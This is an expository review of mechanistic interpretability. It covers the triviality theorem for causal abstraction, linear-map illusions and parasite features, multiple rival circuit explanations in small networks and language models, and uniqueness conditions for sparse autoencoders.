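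An unrestricted map avoids this difficulty. We can number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let φ turn the activation for input k into the coordinates (k, k). Each coordinate alone then identifies the input. We let the first coordinate stand for V. Swapping V from (1, 1) into (1, 0) gives (4, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can still choose which activation it corresponds to. We know from the 4 that V is now 0, and from the 3 that x₁ is 1, so the algorithm's answer is 1. We therefore let φ⁻¹ turn (4, 3) into an activation for which the network outputs 1, such as (1, 1.2).

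The algorithm's answer is 1 for three of the twelve mixed pairs like this and 0 for the other nine. If we choose an unused activation with the right output for each pair, all sixteen possible swaps agree with the algorithm, although nothing in the network computes whether the inputs differ.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Because no layer loses information, a single new coordinate can identify everything that has happened in the run so far, and the spare neuron carries that record forward. Because every output is reachable, there is always an activation that a mixture can correspond to. Countably many inputs produce only countably many mixtures, while a layer of real-valued neurons has uncountably many states, so there are always unused activations.

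The network only has to keep its inputs apart, answer correctly when nobody intervenes, and be able to produce each output. The map supplies the algorithm's answers to all the swaps, much as the labels on the rock supplied the program. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

### Whether real networks meet the conditions

Text and digital images meet the condition on inputs because there are countably many finite token strings and countably many digital images, but inputs made of arbitrary real numbers do not. Computers also round activations, so the number of unused activations is finite in practice, though enormous.

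The condition that no layer loses information is more demanding, because ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero. The hand-built equality network violates it. Its first hidden layer is the same for (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), because both left pairs match. This loss of information is a property of the network, and it rules out some algorithms under every alignment. Suppose an algorithm stores x₁ itself and compares it with x₂ later. With (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base, taking x₁ from (1, 1, 0, 0) should change the answer, and taking it from (0, 0, 0, 0) should not. But these two sources have identical activations in that layer, so no map, however complicated, can make the swaps differ.

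Many networks seem to discard less. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information about its input, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activation in any of ten repetitions. Some activations were very close, however. Among pairs of inputs that agreed on both equality comparisons, the smallest distance was about 0.085 at the input and 0.0003 in the third layer, so a map must be very precise to tell such inputs apart.

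Reachability can fail in a language model whose last layer is narrow compared with its vocabulary, because some tokens may never be the model's top prediction. Earlier work suggests that this is rare in practice. The condition that the algorithm fits in the network excludes algorithms with more successive steps than the network has layers, but large networks have room for most simple hypotheses. The last condition, that the network solves the task, is necessary because swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so no map can then correct a wrong answer.

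Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. They think it applies to their own account of implementation and plausibly to the earlier causal accounts. Whether it applies to Chalmers's account depends on what counts as a part. Chalmers requires parts of the physical system, but each coordinate in the proof is a function of a whole layer. Someone who accepts only neurons as parts can therefore reject the construction, but would also have to reject the rotated alignment that researchers used to find the equality algorithm in a trained network.

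Geiger, Harding and Icard do not treat the result as a refutation. They compare it with theorems in control theory and related fields according to which any agent that performs well enough must contain some model of its environment. People usually welcome those theorems, even though they also place no limit on how the model maps onto the agent. On this reading, the proof shows how to control a network through the variables of any chosen algorithm, but leaves open whether that algorithm is a good explanation.

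### Maps that researchers can find

A map that exists in principle may be impossible to learn from data. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing power. The weakest was the identity map, which leaves the neurons unchanged, so they only had to search for the best neurons to assign to each variable. The next were linear maps of the kind that DAS uses. The most powerful were reversible neural networks, which need not be linear but are one-to-one by design, so the input can be recomputed from the output.

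The first task was hierarchical equality, with four inputs of four numbers each. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons each and answered more than 99% of cases correctly. The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the algorithm that makes both comparisons aligned well in the early layers and much less well in the third. A researcher who used only linear maps would conclude that the two comparisons are easiest to find early in the network. But with a ten-layer reversible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The decline in the third layer therefore reflects a real limit on what a linear map can isolate there.

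All the maps failed on one algorithm, which stores the first input and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50%, about what guessing would achieve. A reversible map trained on only 1,000 swaps reached over 99% on those swaps, but one trained on 1,280,000 did not exceed 55% even on its training data. This suggests that the map lacked the capacity to fit so many cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that reversible networks failed to learn the required maps, which is true of this algorithm but not of the ones based on equality.

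The results on untrained networks are more troubling. The most complex reversible map reached over 80% IIA for the equality algorithm on a network with random weights. That network does not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover it, but the proof suggests why the map could succeed. The network's own errors are unavoidable only when a swap changes nothing. Most swaps mix two different inputs, and a flexible map can place the mixture wherever the network happens to give the desired answer.

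The second task was indirect object identification, which requires a language model to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana, because Kristi is the giver. The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated, and it outputs the other name. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and swapped activations in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet with a reversible map, alignment was essentially perfect for all four models before training. For the two smaller models, alignment was lower after training, perhaps because their activations become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the relevant information harder to extract.

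The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A four-layer map did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end of training.

This leads to the "non-linear representation dilemma." Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. If they allow any map, a perfect score no longer distinguishes a trained network from a random one. Any choice in between requires trading off a map's accuracy against its complexity, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

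### Three ways to restrict the map

The most common response is to keep maps linear. Each block in a transformer begins by multiplying its input by matrices, so later layers can easily read a variable that a linear map can isolate. The Pythia results also support this response, because the IIA of linear maps rose with the model's ability to do the task, while the eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this evidence suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may supply part of the solution.

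Whether networks encode their variables linearly is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one variable to another. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter, Minder and colleagues list this as evidence against linear representation, while Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it as a linear feature with more than one dimension. Both descriptions are defensible. A rotation can isolate the plane containing the circle, but no linear map can turn position on the circle into a single number. Restricting the search to linear maps therefore relies on a hypothesis about networks that a researcher cannot test with linear maps alone.

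A second proposal is to allow complex maps but penalise them for their complexity. Researchers had the same argument some years earlier about probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the property itself instead of finding it in the network. To address this, researchers suggested measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and scoring probes by the length of the description they need. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, that debate was never resolved.

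The map's complexity provides some information about the network. The simplest map that aligned the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with the algorithm became simpler during training, and training changed only the network. But the measure also depends on the family of maps, here reversible networks with a certain number of layers, and the researcher still has to decide how much complexity is too much.

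Geiger, Harding and Icard offer a reason to prefer simplicity that goes beyond taste. They cite evidence that neural networks, like people, tend to learn compact solutions, and that compact algorithms sometimes replace memorised answers at about the time a network starts to generalise. This evidence supports looking for simple algorithms in trained networks. It gives less support to the claim that the map between algorithm and network must be simple, because a network could still represent a compact solution with a complicated geometry.

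The remaining proposal is to require that an alignment generalise. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a fixed set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn it from a sample or that a learned map will work on other inputs. In a further experiment on indirect object identification, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and IIA was low.

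An ordinary held-out test is not enough to expose a bad map, though. The scores of over 80% and nearly 100% on untrained networks were for swaps not used to train the maps, and the paper leaves open why the maps generalised so well. Testing on new inputs exposes a bad map only if those inputs differ from the old ones in a way that matters, and someone has to decide which differences matter. New names are an obvious choice because people think of the task as applying to any two names.

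Geiger, Harding and Icard deliberately accept this dependence because they link good explanations to predicting new cases. They mention work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as asking whether a price falls within a range when the price is in Turkish lira. Of the three restrictions, this one makes the result depend most on the network, because the network's behaviour on the inputs researchers choose determines whether the prediction comes true.

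### How linear maps can mislead

Even the linear restriction does not guarantee that an alignment reflects what a network does. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that arises when researchers swap activations along a single direction. It can occur in an activation of just two numbers, (d, s). The first number, d, is 1 or −1 depending on the feature of interest, but later layers read only s, which is 0 on every input.

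We now swap only the component along the diagonal direction, (1, 1). If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), they differ by (2, 0). The part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the swap produces the activation (0, 1). This changes s from 0 to 1, which changes the output, so the network appears to use the feature. But the feature never affects s in an ordinary run. The swap used information from d, which has no influence on the output, to activate a dormant pathway through s.

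Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied in 2024 that such a swap isn't always a mistake. A network may store a feature in a direction that only partly matches the one later layers read. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) when the feature is present and (−1, −1) when it is absent. Swapping the diagonal component then also changes d, which later layers ignore, yet the swap correctly captures how the network uses the feature. So a swap can change something the network ignores without the result being an illusion. The two cases still differ in an important way, because s varies with the feature on ordinary inputs in this example but never varies in the earlier one. Researchers can tell them apart by recording s.

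That check may not be enough when the network normally uses the direction that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) construct an example from English grammar in *Parasite Features*. A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are", so some direction in its activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The example adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. The example then tests an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

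Suppose the verb-number direction has the value −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and "are" is the more likely continuation whenever the value is positive. With gender as the first coordinate and verb number as the second, "The man next to the counter" has the activation (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −0.5). Swapping the diagonal component from the woman sentence into the man sentence gives (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The opposite swap gives (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is". Both results match the absurd algorithm, even though the neuron that supplied the gender cannot affect anything.

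The authors call such a combination a parasite feature. It links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create one if the inputs form two sufficiently tight groups. The exact condition is

gap ÷ spread > (max + s) ÷ 2d

Here each group lies at least d from zero along the separating direction, on opposite sides, and spread is the largest difference within a group. The output switches once the value along the steering direction passes s or −s. Max is the largest absolute value of any input along that direction, and gap is the smallest distance between any input and a switching point. The map must magnify the difference between the groups, which is at least 2d, enough to move an activation by as much as max + s. The same magnification must keep differences within a group no larger than gap. The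 inequality means that some magnification meets both requirements. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

They then looked for parasite features in real models, using maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates. In Pythia 1B, these maps were flexible enough that intervening on the subject's gender controlled the verb's number. Rotations alone had some effect but did not consistently align gender with number.

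In the gender example, the model's ordinary outputs rule out the absurd algorithm, because without intervention the model continues the woman sentence with "is". Ordinary outputs do not rule out the algorithm tested in the paper's other case, two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The model gets about 99% of these sums right, and a published benchmark had proposed that it might use a variable for carrying a one. Suppose the base sum is 27 + 64 = 91, which involves a carry, and the source sum is 18 + 11 = 29, which does not. If the model has a carry variable, replacing its base value with its source value should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible map produced the predicted answers with high accuracy.

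Several further tests suggest that the variable was parasitic. The researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry and sums without one formed separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when the activations moved along the other diagonal. When the same method was applied to genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The researchers could also use the direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one to change answers by amounts other than 10, which carrying a one would not explain.

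Removing the plane lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The drop is slightly larger than chance variation among the random planes would suggest, but far too small for a variable that addition depends on. Because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the result as strong evidence, but not proof, that addition does not depend on the plane. They add that the model may still represent the carry in a non-linear way that the map did not find.

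To call a feature parasitic, researchers have to know that its two directions are unrelated, and the paper acknowledges that "unrelated" is hard to define. It offers two signs of independence. The first is that movement along the separating direction leaves the steering boundary where it was, which researchers can check in the network. The second is that the two directions concern distinct and causally unrelated features of the training data. For gender and verb number, people judge this from what they already know about English, but they may have no comparable knowledge about a newly discovered feature.

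## Rival explanations of the same network

The triviality theorem depends on allowing maps unlimited flexibility, so stricter rules might still leave only one explanation for each network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for them to list candidate explanations and check each one. They used the neurons directly, without rotations or learned maps. Almost every network that had a valid explanation had more than one, and some had hundreds of thousands. How much this matters depends on whether the explanations compete.

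### When two explanations are rivals

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together determine its parameters uniquely. For example, if a researcher can observe only the sum of two unknown quantities, the sum is identifiable but the individual quantities are not. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if exactly one explanation meets the stated criteria for validity. They call two explanations "incompatible" (here, "rivals") if both concern the same behaviour and simplify the network by the same method, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

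Under this definition, explanations that differ only in their level of detail are not rivals. For example, the comparing circuit and a neuron-by-neuron description of the hand-built equality network simplify the network to different degrees, and both can be correct.

It is harder to say when two explanations are merely notational variants. A well-known test case is the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian formulation uses position x and velocity v and derives the motion from ½mv² − ½kx², while the Hamiltonian uses position and momentum p and derives it from p²/2m + ½kx². Méloux and colleagues cite the two as theories that coexist although they posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions. But the equation p = mv translates every state of the spring from one formulation to the other, so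 they describe the same system in different variables, and no experiment on the spring could favour either. They differ only in what they hold fixed. Doubling the mass and leaving "everything else" alone doubles the momentum in the Lagrangian formulation, which holds velocity fixed, but halves the velocity in the Hamiltonian, which holds momentum fixed. The comparing and copying circuits differed in the same way. Two explanations of a network are rivals in a stronger sense if they disagree about the result of some intervention even after translation.

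*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a general test for variants. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that any model that fits one also fits the other. The two formulations of the spring pass this test. Sun and Toneva find that equivalence becomes pathological without a fixed level of abstraction, so the test needs one. It also needs a limit on the permitted maps. Otherwise, by the triviality theorem, any two algorithms that solve the task and fit in the network would be equivalent.

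Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They alter components outside a network's circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged, and compare the activations of the resulting variants with those of another network. If the two networks share an interpretation, a network should resemble its own variants no more than it resembles the other network. In one experiment, they wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another but only 0.01 to the counting ones. Equivalence therefore seems to be a matter of degree, at least on this measure. The experiments compare different networks, so they do not show which of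 two explanations of a single network is correct.

### Counting explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched for explanations of it in the two ways common in interpretability research.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Researchers tried this on a network that computes XOR. They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections, one combination at a time, and ran what remained on its own. In 85 cases, the remaining circuit still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activity on the XOR inputs. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

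The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They took a combination of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes XOR, searched for neurons that could serve as its intermediate steps, and tested the candidates with interchange interventions. Two algorithms alone had a total of 159 minimal mappings to the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. A mapping is minimal if it doesn't merely restrict another valid mapping to a narrower range of activations.

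The number of explanations increases quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logic gates, with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search considered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network's components.

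Many of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. For one circuit in another XOR network, the paper lists all 24 readings. Their cut-offs imply that each first-layer neuron has three levels of activity, depending on whether neither, one or both inputs are 1. A logic gate has only two values, so each reading has to split the three levels into two groups. The neuron becomes a gate for "not both" or for "neither", depending on which side of the middle level the cut falls. A variable that counts the inputs equal to 1 would cover both readings.

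Other readings differ only about cases that never occur. In two of them, a second-layer neuron has the same cut-off, but one labels it "P or Q" and the other "P", where P is "not both inputs are 1" and Q is "neither input is 1". The labels disagree only when P is false and Q is true, which is impossible because both inputs would have to be 1 and neither could be. Merging readings that differ only in this way reduces their number from 24 to 6. A researcher could also decide between such labels by forcing the impossible combination and observing the neuron, but the method that produced the readings checks only ordinary inputs.

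In the same network, four of the 56 candidate algorithms had valid mappings, with twelve mappings in total. One algorithm computes "not both, and at least one", and another computes "not (both or neither)". These are logically equivalent, and their mappings use the same neurons, differing only in which level of activity counts as 1. The other two algorithms are related in the same way, so the twelve mappings amount to six.

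More than one explanation still remains. One mapping locates "at least one input is 1" in the first neuron of the first hidden layer, while another locates it in the third. Each passes every interchange test, and relabelling cannot turn one into the other. Both test results are facts about the network, and the mappings conflict only if each is taken as the complete account of where the network keeps that information. Similarly, each of the 85 circuits is sufficient to compute XOR, and they conflict only if each is proposed as *the* circuit. Méloux and colleagues show that published work often uses the phrase "the circuit", which implies that there is only one.

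In these experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They consider a pragmatic alternative that accepts several explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the network, but this means giving up the claim that any one of them is how the network works.

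### From toy networks to language models

In the toy networks, wider layers raised the number of explanations, but training on more tasks lowered it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on one to six gates at once, the number fell significantly as the gates increased to four and showed no clear change after that. A plausible reason for the drop is that a network with several tasks has less spare capacity for redundant copies. Language models are far wider than the toy networks and learn far more tasks, so the toy results don't predict whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

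A somewhat larger example is a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It has two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by several layers of three. Méloux and colleagues split it in two and searched only the small part at the end, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with any valid circuit in the large part, and the whole large part counts as one, so the full network has at least 3,209. The network's designers made the last part tiny to make the search possible, so we can infer little from this result about redundancy within wide layers. But it does show that learning from images does not by itself remove the problem.

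Researchers cannot test every subset of neurons in a language model, but they can test every subset of a small group. The interpretability company Goodfire reported that Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but switched to "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change, and whether removing different ones would work as well. The experiments used four smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

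Three of the models answered riddles that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model answers only the first step ("Simba" in this example). The model then preferred the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect. The effect rarely required all 12 selected neurons. For the Lion King riddle, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

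In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each sufficient. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence was low, as measured by the margin between its scores for the right answer and for the first-step answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin.

This may follow from simple arithmetic. The neurons' effects roughly add up, though a group's combined effect is somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 4, any five neurons change the answer, and the 12 contain two separate groups of five. If the margin is 7, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. So the number of alternatives depends on how close the model was to changing its answer, as well as on how it computes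 the answer.

In that case, a single description of each neuron's contribution covers all the separate subsets, so they are not evidence of rival mechanisms. They refute only the claim that a particular group is *the* group responsible. The link with confidence is also tentative, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and did not confirm the separate subsets by having the models write out answers. Yavuz cites stronger evidence from Chen and colleagues, who found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models.

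The remaining model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered its margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The values were almost the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of about 2.5. Zeroing therefore removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any answer. The replacement test gave no sign that these neurons held information about a particular city, such as Paris. The two methods sometimes agree. For neurons that Yavuz selected by zeroing in the two-step riddles, values from another riddle did about as much damage as zeros in Qwen3-1.7B.

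### A dispute over group multiplication

Researchers have also disagreed about how to explain a trained network without setting out to find alternative explanations. In one case, the networks learn to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five items into the single permutation that has the same effect. The 120 possible permutations form the group S₅. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to a number that depends on the right one.

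Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and then gives each possible answer c the score

trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab. For example, if the matrices reorder five coordinates, the trace counts the coordinates that stay in place. Undoing c and then applying ab leaves all five in place only if c = ab.

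Chughtai and colleagues had considerable evidence for their account. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores: the "sign" representation, which records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation, whose trace is one less than the number of items the permutation leaves in place. The tables that encode the inputs could have used up to 120 dimensions but used only 17, the number these representations need. The researchers also reported that they could extract ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, and that removing the parts that were essential under their account destroyed performance.

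Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion about how the network works. They noticed that the inputs to most neurons take only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole coset. The most important cosets here each contain all the permutations that put a particular item in a particular position.

A neuron of this kind can test whether the combined permutation puts item 5 in position 1. The right permutation acts first and moves item 5 to an intermediate position. The left permutation then moves the item in a particular intermediate position to position 1. Item 5 ends up there exactly when the two intermediate positions are the same. The neuron's left input is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the left permutation's intermediate position. Its right input is the negative of the number for the right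 permutation's intermediate position, so the inputs add up to zero only when the positions match. If the neuron fires, item 5 is not in position 1. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so this neuron misses some mismatches and other neurons have to cover them. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of item and position, and together they determine the answer.

These accounts are rivals under the definition above because they give different intermediate steps for the same behaviour of the same kind of network, but they predict much the same outputs. The trace that Chughtai and colleagues found in the scores counts the items that ab and c put in the same position. This is also the number of these cosets that ab and c share, so Stander and colleagues argued that the earlier evidence fitted their own coset account as well. They could not find the matrices in the weights, apart from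 the simple sign representation, and found no matrix multiplication.

Stander and colleagues also tested their account with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of only the left or only the right inputs reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both kept it at 100%, as expected if zero sums carry the information. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a neuron respond to any nonzero sum, further reduced the networks' already small error. They thought the matrix account would not predict this odd result.

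The interventions were less decisive than they seemed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on a network that could not fit the coset account and got results in the same direction. They concluded that both earlier accounts had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not specified how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Many numbers cancel in the right cases, and Stander and colleagues had not said which of them the network uses or why its output weights have the values they do.

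The account that Wu and colleagues offer combines the two. For the standard representation, it uses five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each item. Each matrix ρ(x) moves these vectors into one another's places. For two of the vectors, b and b′, and a fixed vector a, a neuron computes

ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

where x and y are the permutations to combine. The matrix ρ(x) only exchanges the five vectors, so bᵀρ(x)a has just five possible values, which gives the coset pattern. The values are also combinations of the entries of ρ(x), which gives the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues saw. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, with the same a throughout. Wu and colleagues prove that a function shows both patterns exactly when it has this form.

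The combined account also explains the previously puzzling finding that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional representation. The other representation needs at least ten vectors instead of five, so a complete circuit takes 100 neurons instead of 25.

To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores every other answer. It then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Whenever the margin is larger than that limit, the real network must be right. Because the idealised network is symmetric, the program has to run it only once, whereas a direct test requires all 14,400 pairs of permutations. An explanation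 that misses important structure gives a poor guarantee, because the real network differs too much from the idealised one.

A program based on the combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, in about a third of the time a direct test takes. A program based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any of the networks. This is stronger evidence for the combined account than against the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have been too pessimistic about the coset account.

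The matter is therefore only partly settled. The patterns in individual neurons are not in dispute, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies mathematically how training produces the one that involves representations. But Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. In many of the others, the vector a varies from neuron to neuron or some pairs of vectors have no neuron. All the networks show both of the original patterns, so Wu and colleagues could not have told from either pattern that half of the networks work differently from the proposed account, and they found out only when their proofs failed.

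## What sparse autoencoders assume about a network

Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity, in the sense of using few neurons and connections, did not single out one explanation of the toy networks they studied. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead limit how many directions add up to each activation. Mathematicians have proved that such a limit can leave only one decomposition out of infinitely many, but the proofs depend on conditions that a trained network may not meet.

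### When sparsity leaves one dictionary

Suppose every activation is exactly h = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z lists their strengths. Without further constraints, many choices of D fit, because for any invertible matrix M, the directions DM with the strengths M⁻¹z give the same activation. But M⁻¹z usually has many nonzero entries even if z has few, so requiring the strengths to have few nonzero entries rules out most alternatives.

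If the dictionary D is known, each activation has only one sparse code under two conditions. At most k directions are active at once, and any set of up to 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If two such codes z and z′ gave the same activation, D(z − z′) would be 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, linear independence implies that z − z′ = 0, so the codes are identical. The independence condition fails for k = 2 if the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), because the activation (1, 1) can then be written either as the sum of the first two directions or as a multiple of the diagonal.

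Finding the sparsest code generally requires searching through combinations of directions, as Donoho and Elad (2003) explain in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. The usual SAE penalty uses a common shortcut, which is to minimise the sum of the absolute strengths.

Interpretability researchers have only the activations, so they must find the dictionary too. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that enough varied data determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions. For a dictionary of m directions with k active at a time, the theorem uses k × C(m, k)² activations, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from m. With six directions and two active, the formula gives 2 × 15² = 450 activations. With 16,384 directions and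 64 active, the number of activations has more than 360 digits.

That many activations are sufficient, but fewer may be enough. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results showing that only about r log r samples are enough for r directions, if the strengths are suitably random and no more than roughly √r directions are active at a time. Those results cover dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, whereas SAEs usually have many more.

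Real activations may break the conditions for uniqueness in several ways:

- SAEs do not rebuild a language model's activations exactly. Garfinkle and Hillar extended the uniqueness result to noisy data, but an SAE's errors may be more than noise.
- Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active on a given input.
- Some feature directions may be combinations of others.
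- Some combinations of features never occur, and some features always occur together. A text about jazz is also a text about music.
- Some features may not be single directions.

Conditions on the data can also come close to assuming the result they are used to prove. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* remarks that a non-degeneracy condition in the literature "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start", though it is not restrictive in practice. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early interim report, found that SAEs could recover the true features of artificial data, but its results on a small language model differed enough that it called for further experiments.

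### Colours and shapes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how sparsity can select the wrong parts. A network represents objects that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two are active on every input. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active and sparsity favours this SAE.

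Suppose the network stores "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length one, each with strength 1. As with the activation (3, 3) earlier, a single latent along the diagonal has a lower total activation (√2, about 1.41) than two separate latents (2). Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, so the penalty favours the combined latent even though the network stores colour and shape separately.

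Varying the strengths doesn't remove the incentive. If blue has strength 2 and square has strength 1, the activations of separate latents total 3. A dictionary that also contains "blue square" can represent the same input with that latent at 1.41 and "blue" at 1, for a total of 2.41. Both versions use two active latents and reconstruct the input perfectly.

The uniqueness results can also favour combined features over separate ones, depending on the data and on how many active latents the researcher allows. If colour and shape always have equal strength, every activation lies along one of nine directions, and the nine-latent dictionary is the only one of its size that can reconstruct every activation with one active latent. If the strengths vary independently, one active latent is no longer enough, and the separate colours and shapes are the only six directions that can reconstruct every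 activation with two.

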